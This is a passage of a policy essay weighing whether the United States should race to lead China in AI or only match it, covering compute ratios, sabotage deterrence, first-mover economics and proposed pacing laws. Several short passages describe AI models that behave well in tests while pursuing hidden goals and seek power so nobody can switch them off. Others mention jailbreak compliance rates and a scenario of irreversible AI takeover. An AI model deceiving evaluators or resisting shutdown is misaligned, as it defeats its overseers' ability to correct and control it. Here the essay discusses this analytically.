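If *a* is negative, rivals copy the leader's technology and the quality gap tends to close, but if *a* is positive, better AI helps to build still better AI and the gap contributes to its own growth. The leader also learns from using its AI, at a rate *b*, and better AI encourages wider use, at a rate *c*. *d* is always negative, because markets saturate and followers adopt the technology too.

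Both gaps close in the long run if *a* + *d* is negative and *ad* is greater than *bc*. Otherwise they grow. For example, suppose *a* and *d* are both −0.2, so *ad* is 0.04. If *b* and *c* are both 0.1, *bc* is 0.01 and the lead fades. If *b* and *c* are both 0.3, *bc* is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though rivals are copying the technology. A leader can therefore extend its lead without an intelligence explosion if its AI improves with use and each improvement brings in more users.

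Money can have the same effect. When chips are scarce, a richer leader can buy more of them, deploy more AI, learn more from it and get richer still. The shortage then protects the leader instead of slowing it down.

Sytsma ran the full model 4,000 times with different values, over 20 years. The leader began with a head start of between three and 24 months, and investment responded to its success either quickly or slowly. Averaged over both speeds of investment, the results were:

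| Head start | Gap closes | Gap grows, but less than 100-fold | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

A longer head start made the final gap larger but hardly changed the chance that the gap would close. For Anthropic's target, this means a 24-month lead is worth more than a three-month one if the feedback favours the leader, but both leads fade if it doesn't.

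The percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for *a*, so they are not forecasts. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs started with a self-reinforcing AI lead, which guarantees a growing gap in this model. More than three-quarters of those runs reached the 100-fold gap. Only about one in 18 of the others did, nearly all through investment in chips. In the middle column, the leader was on average only 30% richer after 20 years, well short of domination.

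Some of the assumptions also favour the leader. Sytsma reached the upper limit of 0.5 by assuming that only the leader automates AI research and that a quarter of the resulting speed-up survives copying. But a rival a few months behind would probably automate its own research soon afterwards. Even the fastest copying in the simulations takes more than two years to halve a gap in quality, whereas Chinese laboratories have typically matched American models in about seven months. The comparison is loose, because Sytsma's measure covers technology across a whole economy, but it suggests that the simulated leads last too long.

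### Whether the leader can keep its lead

Arbel and Tokson argue that racing ahead speeds up competitors. OpenAI said little about how it had built o1, but the release showed other laboratories what to aim for, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Google published the design of the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google.

How quickly DeepSeek produced R1 is good evidence that a leader's progress helps its followers advance, but a rival that copies after a fixed delay stays the same number of months behind however fast the leader moves. Moving faster does, however, bring both countries to dangerous capabilities sooner.

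Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last. Western companies have led for decades in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, because these depend on factories, capital and tacit knowledge. Supporters of staying ahead can reply that compute is more like those machines than like an idea. Anthropic also expects compute to matter more for finding new ideas as models take over more of the research.

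Compute does reach China through smuggling and foreign data centres, but much more slowly than ideas do. The reply is therefore sound, but restricting compute probably wouldn't secure a 24-month lead. Anthropic cites a study estimating that tighter restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times China's compute. By the Institute for Progress's estimate, that would give a lead of about 11 months, and only if all copying stopped. On the same scale, a 24-month lead would require a compute advantage of about 170 to one. If distillation kept saving Chinese laboratories 6.5 months, even a 12-month lead would require about 50 to one.

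These figures are extrapolated far from a rough estimate, and automated research could make each chip worth more. But they suggest that Anthropic's lower target requires nearly everything to go right, and that its upper target depends on the kind of feedback that Cunningham and colleagues have not yet found.

### What the winner does next

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern asks what a country would do with a lead of a year or two before its rivals caught up. It could hack or bomb their AI programmes, share the technology to placate them, or enjoy a year of very fast growth and then face the same rivals with the same technology. Gwern complains that advocates of racing rarely choose one of these options or explain why a real government would carry it out.

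The American nuclear monopoly is a test of this argument. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union exploded one in August 1949. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, offering to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union refused to accept inspection and controls while the Americans still had the bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union first. Gwern thinks such a plan might in theory have preserved American supremacy but was never going to happen. The United States also had few bombs to attack with at first, about a dozen in 1947 and about 50 in 1948.

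The American nuclear monopoly did not stop communists from taking over Czechoslovakia in 1948, or the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin that summer. It may have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, and it probably reassured countries there while they rebuilt their economies and joined NATO. Those were real benefits, but well short of lasting dominance. The monopoly also lasted four years, much longer than the AI lead Anthropic hopes for.

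Gwern's view that the United States would have been better off never putting itself in that position is less convincing. The Soviet Union had started a small bomb programme during the war and had spies inside the American one, so American restraint might not have prevented a Soviet bomb. The comparison is also limited because an atomic bomb can't help design a better bomb, while superintelligence might offer its owner options nobody has thought of. Gwern doesn't accept this as an answer, because a government would still have to be willing to use those options.

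A short lead can be useful even if it doesn't bring world domination and the leading developer has no plan for what comes after. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Firefox's makers used it to fix more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Defenders had about seven months to repair software before anyone could download a roughly comparable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

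It is much less certain that the leader would use its lead to buy time for safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has pursued dominance with little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Arbel and Tokson report that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Politicians and lobbyists also use the lead over China as a reason to avoid regulation, even though a larger lead ought to leave more room for it.

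A company acting alone cannot use the country's full lead over China to slow down. A laboratory that is a year ahead of China but a few weeks ahead of its American competitors can delay only a few weeks before those competitors catch up. Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run shows that a company will sometimes give up a little of its lead, but using the national lead for a longer slowdown would take an agreement or a law.

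### Why a rival might not wait

If the first premise is right and superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest, then each country has a strong reason to stop any other from building it first.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes this the basis of a theory of deterrence, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival making an aggressive bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project, and because every state expects this, none would make such a bid. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the sabotage could begin with cyberattacks or tampering with models and escalate to destroying data centres or chip supply chains.

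The main criticism is that states may not know when to attack, a serious objection raised in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. A missile launch is visible, but outsiders can't easily see what a laboratory is running internally, and even experts disagree about how capable current models are. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* similarly concludes that deterrence would be stable only if each side could both see enough of the other's work and sabotage it.

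The security that protects a lead from theft could also push a frightened rival towards more violent methods. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

Critics also doubt that anyone would carry out the threat. Rendall and colleagues, citing Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* among others, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they think a government might take the risk if it could see a rival's intelligence explosion under way, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. The LessWrong post *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that the strategies never reach a stable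 equilibrium, so the uncertainty would lead to miscalculation and conflict.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that the urge to sabotage will exist regardless, and that the right measures could make the situation more stable. This is persuasive as a prediction that states will try sabotage, especially the cheap and deniable kind, but less so as a reason to expect deterrence to hold.

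In some of Sytsma's simulations, the follower tried to hold the leader back once the leader was five times as rich, by limiting its chips and slowing its research. When the leader's AI was helping to widen its lead, even the strongest version of this policy prevented the 100-fold gap only 12% of the time. Acting much earlier raised that to about 25%. These results suggest that a follower that believes in runaway AI has good reason to act before the evidence for it is strong.

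The RAND analysts Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to lower the stakes instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. During the Cold War, a country whose submarines could survive a surprise attack had less need to strike first. The comparison works for surviving sabotage, but it is harder to see how a country could ride out a rival's superintelligence if that superintelligence did bring dominance.

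### Whether the rival would be worse

Anthropic's evidence against the Chinese government is strongest on repression. Officials already use AI for censorship, and in Xinjiang they have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to control ethnic minorities. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish the population, and those people can refuse. Anthropic fears that powerful AI would remove the need for these people.

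It also describes Chinese laboratories as less careful. Only three of 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025. CAISI found that one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These are fair criticisms of the laboratories, but they are weak evidence of how the Chinese government would handle a superintelligence. A ruling party preoccupied with its own power has a selfish reason to stop any AI it can't control, though its officials might be afraid to report that something had gone wrong.

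Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home. If superintelligence lets a government do without the cooperation of soldiers and officials, elections and courts would protect people less than they do now. It is still reasonable to prefer an American lead because the United States starts with much stronger checks on its leaders than China does, but the technology could undermine those checks.

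It also matters whether China is racing to superintelligence. Advocates tend to assume that it would race whatever the United States did. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the public statements they would expect from a country in such a race, and note that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from American technology companies. Mateusz, like Chan, thinks Beijing is mostly interested in specific applications of AI. Anthropic disagrees, citing the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and chips. But a government can spend that much without seeking world domination. If China isn't racing yet, it could start in response to an American race to superintelligence.

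A more basic objection is that the winner may not stay in control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) distinguishes people who expect superintelligence to give its owner dominance from people who expect humanity to lose control of it, whoever builds it. Rendall and colleagues explain why control could fail. Training rewards a model for what it does without revealing why it does it, so a model can behave well in tests while pursuing some other goal. Almost any goal is also easier to achieve if the model has more power and nobody can switch it off.

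Who wins matters only if people keep control, so the two risks have to be weighed together. In this invented example, an American victory is worth 1 and a loss of control is worth 0. The last two columns show each policy's average value, depending on how bad a Chinese victory would be.

| Policy | Chance of beating China | Risk of losing control | Value if a Chinese victory is worth 0 | Value if it is worth 0.5 |
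|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 60% | 10% | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Racing | 80% | 25% | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Whether racing is the better policy depends on how bad one thinks a Chinese victory would be. On a scale where losing control is 0 and an American victory is 1, racing is better for anyone who values a Chinese victory below about 0.29, and worse for anyone who values it above that. Armstrong and colleagues call this attitude toward a rival's victory enmity, and it explains why people who agree about the technical risks can still disagree about racing.

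### Which premises carry the most weight

One way to test the argument is to drop each premise in turn. Without the belief that a Chinese lead would be worse, there would be little reason for a national race, but most people in the American debate accept some version of that belief. A lead of seven months instead of 24 would still have some benefit, as the Firefox repairs showed.

The argument loses much more force if AI offers no decisive advantage. An American lead in AI would then be like a lead in any other important industry, as Arbel and Tokson say. The government could weigh it against safety as it does in those industries. It would still make sense to restrict chip sales and protect model weights, but not to accept a high risk of catastrophe. And if the leader won't give up some of its lead to work on safety, being ahead doesn't reduce the danger of losing control of AI.

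The case for racing at great risk rests mainly on the beliefs that being first is decisive and that the winner will use its position well. Most of the evidence for the first belief comes from models that assume strong self-improvement, and most of the evidence for the second from the stated intentions of people who want to win.

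## The argument for matching rather than leading

If being first in AI isn't decisive, staying level with the leader may be good enough. But followers have very different reasons for following. Moonshot trails American laboratories partly because it can't get enough chips. A richer company might follow by choice, because copying is cheaper than discovering. The United States has enough chips to pull further ahead of China, but it could choose to stay level and use the spare chips for something else. Evidence that following is profitable for a company is therefore only weak evidence that a superpower should try it.

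### What companies gain by moving second

*First-Mover Advantages* (1988), by the management scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, is still the standard account of why pioneers win or lose. A pioneer can learn from experience before its rivals do, or patent what it finds. It can take scarce assets, such as the best sites and suppliers, and win customers who later find it expensive to switch. Followers can copy the pioneer's research for less than the pioneer spent on it, and wait to see which technology customers want. They may also adapt faster when the market changes, because the pioneer has already invested in the old product.

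Early studies found that pioneers had an advantage. Robinson and Fornell (1985), in *Sources of Market Pioneer Advantages in Consumer Goods Industries*, found that pioneers had an average market share of 29%, compared with 17% for early followers and 13% for late entrants. But their data left out companies that had failed. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, used reports from the time to study 50 kinds of product, and found that nearly half the pioneers had failed and that the average pioneer's share was only 10%.

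Copying still takes money and time. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner studied 48 new products and found that imitating one cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long. A follower also needs a way to make and sell the copy. In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), David Teece gives the example of EMI, a British company that brought the CT scanner to the United States in 1973. Within six years it lost the lead to rivals such as General Electric, which already made and serviced hospital equipment.

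In AI, the pioneer's best advantage is probably access to scarce assets, because a laboratory with the leading model can raise money to buy chips that others then can't get. Its hold on customers is weaker, since a developer can switch between hundreds of models through OpenRouter. Google released its chatbot months after ChatGPT, but it had its own chips, data centres and customers to help it catch up.

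### Whether following laboratories can pay their way

The cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls very quickly. An older CNAS forecast put the decline at about 1,000-fold over five years, or fourfold a year. At that rate, a laboratory that reaches the leader's level seven months later would pay about 45% of what the leader paid.

But by then the leader is spending more. If its training budget triples every year, as OpenAI's total compute budget roughly did between 2025 and 2026, it grows 1.9-fold in seven months. A follower that wants to stay seven months behind then needs about a quarter of the leader's current training budget, so its own spending must keep growing too. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue more generally that falling costs let more developers reach a given level of capability, but also let each developer do more with its money, so the biggest spenders can still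 reach new capabilities first. Chinese laboratories also miss some of the savings, because part of the fall in costs comes from better chips.

A laboratory that could copy everything OpenAI learned from research before its final training runs would save far more than the imitators Mansfield studied, but the spending data don't show whether Chinese laboratories manage this.

Followers' income is small. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. That is about a thirtieth as much per company. 80,000 Hours adds that it is very hard to make money from models anyone can download. Followers also have lower costs. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Still, a company with a thirtieth of the leader's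 income can't pay for a quarter of the leader's training budget out of sales. Alibaba can draw on its other businesses, while Moonshot needs investors. Those investors may be hoping for more than second place, since catching up makes it easier to overtake the leaders later, according to Epoch AI.

### China's way of following

China's strategy of preferring cheap, widely used models to the most capable ones depends on keeping costs down, and Chan describes how Chinese companies do this. Many use a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only some of a model's parameters for each token. DeepSeek developed a form of attention, the mechanism that relates words in a text to one another, that requires less computation, and Z.ai adopted it. Alibaba and Moonshot store their models' weights less precisely to save memory. American laboratories also use such methods, but Chan thinks the methods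 are much more central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity.

The models then spread abroad because their weights are open. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over a year, and developers have made more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen. Lohn points out that American companies can run these models on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to OpenAI or Anthropic. The free models undercut American sales and reduce the influence the United States would have as the world's supplier. But a download may not lead to a product, so these figures are better evidence of popularity among developers than of economic power.

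At home, the Chinese government promotes wide use of AI through its "AI Plus" programme. It also wants AI in machines, where China's manufacturers are strong. The robot maker Unitree built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that applications are the part of AI China is most likely to dominate.

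A weakness of this strategy is that wide use in China depends on the country's limited chip supply, whereas foreign users can run open-weight models on their own chips.

Chan attributes the strategy to both necessity and choice, which seems right. Chinese companies are short of chips and money. They would probably push harder at the frontier if they could, since some of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about building human-level AI. The government's behaviour looks more like a choice. It discouraged purchases of American chips to protect Chinese chipmakers, even though this meant shortages. If it cared most about having the best model this year, it would have bought every chip it could. But Beijing may be accepting a delay now to lead later with its own chips.

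### Jeffrey Ding and the spread of technology

The main historical argument that being first matters less than people think comes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). It is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that keep improving and have uses throughout an economy. Ding argues that the country that spreads such a technology most widely gains the most, even if another country invented it or dominates the industry that makes it. To spread it, a country needs a broad supply of engineers who can apply the technology in ordinary firms, not just a few brilliant inventors.

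In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) debate the evidence with Ding. In the first industrial revolution, Britain spread machinery across many trades, helped by institutes that gave mechanics evening lectures. In the second, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools throughout its industry. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, so the rival theory, that power goes to whichever country dominates the leading industries, implied that it would overtake the United States. But computers spread faster through the American economy than through Japan's, and American productivity boomed in the 1990s.

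Japan is the most useful of these cases because the two theories predict different outcomes, but there are other possible explanations for what happened there. David Kang argues that Japan was never likely to catch up because it had far fewer people than America, whereas China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of American output per person to match the American economy. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real. Its economy reached 71% of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now about 65%. This is a good answer on Japan, but it doesn't rule out that China's larger population will help it later.

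Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. He also thinks it offers politicians little, since the benefits take decades to arrive. That delay strengthens the case for matching. If AI takes 20 years to spread through an economy, starting seven months late loses about 3% of that time. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask the harder question of whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. Unlike electricity, AI could do research to improve itself. AI agents that could install themselves in a company might also make a large supply of engineers less important.

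Ding judged the United States better placed than China to spread AI, because it has a wider base of computing skills, although his book came out before China's AI Plus programme. If he is right, the United States could give up part of its lead at the frontier without much loss, provided it put the freed resources into spreading AI. The Brookings commentary *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026) reaches a similar position, that the country needn't be the undisputed leader but must not fall clearly behind.

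### How the stronger side could match

Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals. That lead is small when measured in months. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the real American advantage is compute, so the United States can slow its research while it continues to deploy AI.

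Parrack puts the national advantage at about nine to one, which is plausible. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* estimates that the United States has the equivalent of more than 30 million H100s, compared with about a million in Chinese-made chips and almost another million that China rents abroad. That ratio is 15 to one, or about 11 to one if China's total includes Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggled chips. Legal imports would lower it further.

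A single leading American laboratory has a smaller advantage, about 3.5 to one over its Chinese counterpart. Researchers can't simply divide their work among more computers, because some experiments depend on the results of others. Parrack therefore estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.9 times the research speed when both sides' AI is equally capable. This is close to a square-root rule:

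relative speed = √(relative compute)

| Research compute relative to the Chinese laboratory | Share of the American laboratory's research compute | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 1 |
| 2 | 57% | 1.4 |
| 3.5 | 100% | 1.9 |

An American laboratory could therefore match its rival's research speed with 29% of its compute, leaving 71% for customers, safety research and security. The 29% depends only on the 3.5-to-one compute ratio, not on the square root. Using the Institute for Progress's 16-to-one ratio would lower it to about 6%.

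The comparison between countries is more striking. Suppose China has one unit of compute and uses half for research and half to run models. The United States, with nine units, could match China's research and have 8.5 units left to run models, 17 times as much as China. This assumes a single American research effort, but if four American laboratories each used as much compute for research as all of China, the United States would still have 14 times as much for running models.

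Parrack also thinks a steadier pace might not slow development much, because accidents cause delays too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. And a slower pace would give laboratories time to improve their security.

Security matters even more to this plan than Parrack's figures suggest. A laboratory using twice its rival's research compute would extend its lead, as Parrack expects, only if the rival copies very little. Suppose, as before, that copying closes about 7% of the gap each month and that the rival's own research runs at half the leader's full speed. A seven-month lead would then shrink to about three months if the American laboratory used twice its rival's compute. If it only matched its rival, the lead would also fall to about three months after a year, and then keep shrinking towards zero. Halving the leakage would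 let the laboratory with twice the compute keep a lead of nearly six months. A laboratory that chose matching would have to use the freed chips to improve security before using them for anything else.

### Three objections to the compute argument

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute while the United States can't, because a state can order its companies to share chips, whereas American laboratories are competitors. But the United States has far more compute. If one American laboratory held a fifth of it (a hypothetical share), that laboratory would have 1.8 times as much as all of China. It could use 56% of its chips to match a project that used all of China's, which would leave China with none to run its models. Pooling would mean that matching takes more compute, but it would still be possible.

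A more serious problem arises if export controls fail. Matching takes 29% of a laboratory's research compute when its advantage is 3.5 to one, but half when the advantage is two to one, and 83% at 1.2 to one. The AI Futures Project thinks China may make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stays mediocre, or in the late 2030s if it becomes strict. *The Lithography Lever* warns that if China keeps importing about 90 chipmaking machines a year, as it does now, it could approach or reach parity in AI chipmaking within a decade. The plan therefore works for perhaps five to ten years, and slower progress at the frontier uses up more of that time. A country that intends to match needs chip controls at least as much as one that intends to lead.

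The United States might also fall behind by accident. On Parrack's numbers it could recover, because a laboratory that went back to full speed would gain 0.9 months on its rival every month. It would make up a three-month deficit in a little over three months, as long as the rival's better AI hadn't sped up its research too much.

*AI Race*, an earlier case for American leadership by Prasad and Welch, argues that even a brief loss of the lead would be dangerous. It compares AI to the naval race before the First World War, which had no finish line, so each side's position mattered throughout. If Chinese leaders saw that they had caught up but expected to fall behind again, they might act against Taiwan while they could. This is a real risk, but a government planning a war would have to consider more than benchmark scores, including its opponent's ability to run nine times as much AI.

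### When matching fails

Fast recursive self-improvement is the greatest danger to a country that matches its rivals rather than leading them. Parrack's calculation assumes that compute sets the pace of research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which forecasts the length of tasks AI will be able to handle if compute grows more slowly, makes a similar assumption. It states that its forecast holds only until a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving itself through better software without needing more chips. A rival that reached that point first could pull ahead even with fewer chips.

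Reaction time would then matter much more. Suppose the United States needs three months to notice that China has moved ahead and to switch chips from customers to research. At today's pace, that delay amounts to three months of progress. If automated research has made progress six times faster, the same delay amounts to 18 months of today's progress. Matching is therefore much safer before AI does most of the research than afterwards. A country that wants to rely on spare compute should decide in advance what would make it use that compute, and practise the switch. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest setting thresholds in advance for moving compute the opposite way, from the riskiest research to safety and deployment.

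Followers also depend on leaders to release their models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers what would happen if American laboratories held back each model for another six months. Chinese laboratories would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from, so the true gap might stay the same or grow. The delay would hurt a follower that relies on distillation much more than one with strong research of its own. It would also give China more reason to steal models.

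The United States would have a similar problem if it were the one matching. Chinese laboratories now publish many of their best models, which makes it easy to see how good they are. If they stopped, American officials would have to match capabilities they couldn't see and would probably overestimate.

Governments have misjudged such gaps in both directions. The CIA expected the first Soviet atomic bomb about four years later than it came. A decade later, American politicians warned of a "missile gap", but by late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles. With AI, Qian thinks Americans overestimate China because they mistake resources and ambitions for achievements. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips. When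 Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer.

A matching policy at least has a definite target, but in practice careful matching means keeping a small lead, because estimates of the gap can be wrong. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of two months. A country that aims for exact parity will then be behind about half the time. Aiming for a two-month lead cuts that to about 16%, and a four-month lead to about 2%. Estimates of the gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from about two to eight months, so a standard deviation of two months may be optimistic.

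If both sides prefer to follow, each may wait for the other. Suppose a discovery is worth 12 to each of two companies, and costs 10 to make and 4 to copy. A company that goes first gains 2, and one that copies gains 8. If the two must choose at the same time, then in the only equilibrium where they behave alike, each goes first with a probability of 25%. There is then a 56% chance that neither goes first, even though both would have profited if either had. AI laboratories show little sign of this hesitation, because being first still brings them customers and investors.

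When the discovery is dangerous, advocates of a slowdown may want two governments to wait for each other. But such a pause is fragile if neither side can see what the other is doing, and if each matches its worst guess about the other, both will speed up. An agreement could help. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept one that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to use trade threats to get a mutual deal. If Salib is right about China, an American government willing to settle for parity could offer terms that a government seeking the largest possible lead could not.

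## What restrictions at home cost and what they protect

A country that decides to develop AI more slowly than it could, whether to match a rival or to make time for safety, has to restrict its own companies. Critics usually object that such rules would give China the lead. Rules that slow research could do that, but others mainly slow sales or copying, and a rule that slows copying more than research can lengthen the country's lead.

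### Which side each rule slows

| Restriction | Effect on the leader | Effect on a follower that copies |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and disclosure | Small, unless research has to wait for the results | Almost none |
| Cap on research compute | Slows research directly | Slows it later, because there is less to copy |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Small now, large once AI does most of the research | Slows it later, for the same reason |
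| Delayed release | Costs income, but research can continue | Slows it soon, because it has only older models to distil |
| Limits on who may use a model | Costs income, but research can continue | Slows distillation |
| Compulsory security | Slows research somewhat | Slows theft of weights and ideas |

The more Chinese laboratories copy from American ones, the more an American rule restrains them too. A Chinese laboratory that did all its own research would escape almost everything in the last column.

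Existing American laws are mostly about testing and disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to the biggest developers. According to Astral Codex Ten, they focus on publishing a safety policy, checking whether a model could help cause mass casualties, reporting dangerous results to the government and protecting whistleblowers. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed stronger rules in June 2026. Outside testers would check large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, much as it can ground an unsafe airliner.

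With that power, a testing requirement would delay the release of any model with a serious problem. If the test comes just before public release, though, research can continue, and staff may already be using the model to build its successor. In November Amodei proposed that companies also assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Such a rule could delay research as well.

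### What light rules cost

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated in 2025 how testing and disclosure rules might affect the American lead. Alexander put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models, at about $5 million and $15 million. Alexander allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work, because companies pay higher salaries. Training GPT-6 would probably cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would be about 0.1% of the total. People at the laboratories told Alexander that complexity, staffing and delay would matter more than the tests, and suggested 1% of the training cost to cover everything. A likely next round of rules, with outside audits and location checks on chips, might add another 1%.

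If training costs 2% more, a 10-fold advantage in compute shrinks to 10 ÷ 1.02, or about 9.8-fold. The Institute for Progress estimates that each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months. At that rate, the rules would set the United States back about three days.

Alexander also considers being wrong by a factor of ten, with ten such rules instead of one or two. Ten rules that each added 10% would multiply the cost of training by 2.6 and cut the tenfold advantage to less than fourfold. That would shorten the present lead by about four and a half months, which is most of it. The reassuring answer therefore holds for the bills Alexander was discussing, but is little guide to the effects of heavier regulation.

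Even for light rules, the calculation is flawed because it measures everything in money. A rich company can easily pay for a test, but it can't buy back the time it spends waiting for the result. If a law made staff wait three weeks before using a new model in their research, it could shorten the lead by up to three weeks, however little the test cost. The burden of a testing law therefore depends mostly on what has to stop during the tests. Tests before a public release usually hold up very little, since the major laboratories already run them, as thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

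Alexander is more worried about rules on the people who use AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess it every year for discrimination, tell the people affected and let them appeal. These duties barely affect the cost of training, but they could discourage small organisations from using AI at all. That worry is reasonable because China is relying on wide use of AI, but it has to be weighed against any unfair decisions the law prevents. Chip sales affect the gap far more than any safety law now in force, as Alexander says and the Institute for Progress's forecasts confirm.

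### Four ways to slow down by law

Much heavier measures are under discussion. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking for tools to pace AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed with four options for a law, which forecasters drafted over most of a week.

The simplest restriction is a temporary pause, which the forecasters see as a stopgap. The government would order companies to use all their compute to serve customers, leaving none for training. Companies could prepare by generating training data beforehand, and their engineers could still find more efficient ways to run existing models, but nobody could train a new frontier model.

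A longer-lasting option is to set rules for how companies divide their compute. At least 70% would go to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors inside the companies would check the shares, but they would struggle to tell safety research from capability research because most projects mix the two. Companies would therefore have to publish the code and results of everything done with the safety share. They would then gain little by counting capability research as safety research, because competitors could read it.

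However, a company that must publish its safety experiments won't want to use its best code in them, so the experiments may reveal less about its best models. The forecasters would start the safety share at about 5% and raise it if the system works. They would also bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Otherwise a company could have a friendly customer do its research on the 70% and sell back the results.

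The forecasters assume that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, for a total of 10%. If a laboratory had been using, say, half its compute for research, it would be left with the equivalent of a fifth of its earlier research compute. Parrack's rule is that research speed scales with the square root of compute, so the laboratory's research would run at about 45% of its earlier speed.

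The AI Futures Project also suggests limiting which models may help with AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. In its modelling, this rule allows faster progress than fixed compute shares at first, and slower progress once models are very capable. This is because using an older assistant would slow today's researchers only a little, but would greatly slow a laboratory whose AI did most of the research. The public would also get new models before those models helped to build their successors. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development have little reason to oppose the rule, because on their view it would barely slow research.

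But the rule would not bind Chinese laboratories. If Chinese models are seven months behind American ones, American researchers restricted to nine-month-old models would have slightly weaker AI assistance than Chinese researchers, though many more chips. If the gap is nine months, as ChinaTalk estimates, the two sides would have equally capable AI assistance.

In principle, the forecasters most favour a limit on risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that each company causes a catastrophe in the coming period, and the government would set a maximum. This would reward companies for choosing safer but less efficient designs and allow faster progress whenever the evidence of safety was good. It would also slow companies most when their models were most dangerous, whereas fixed compute shares mostly delay progress early on.

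To illustrate, the forecasters suppose that going from automated programming to AI that beats top experts at almost everything takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Limiting each of three companies to a takeover risk of roughly 1% a month might lower that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead. At that rate, the combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months, so the limit would have to be tighter if the slowdown stretched the period much beyond that. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

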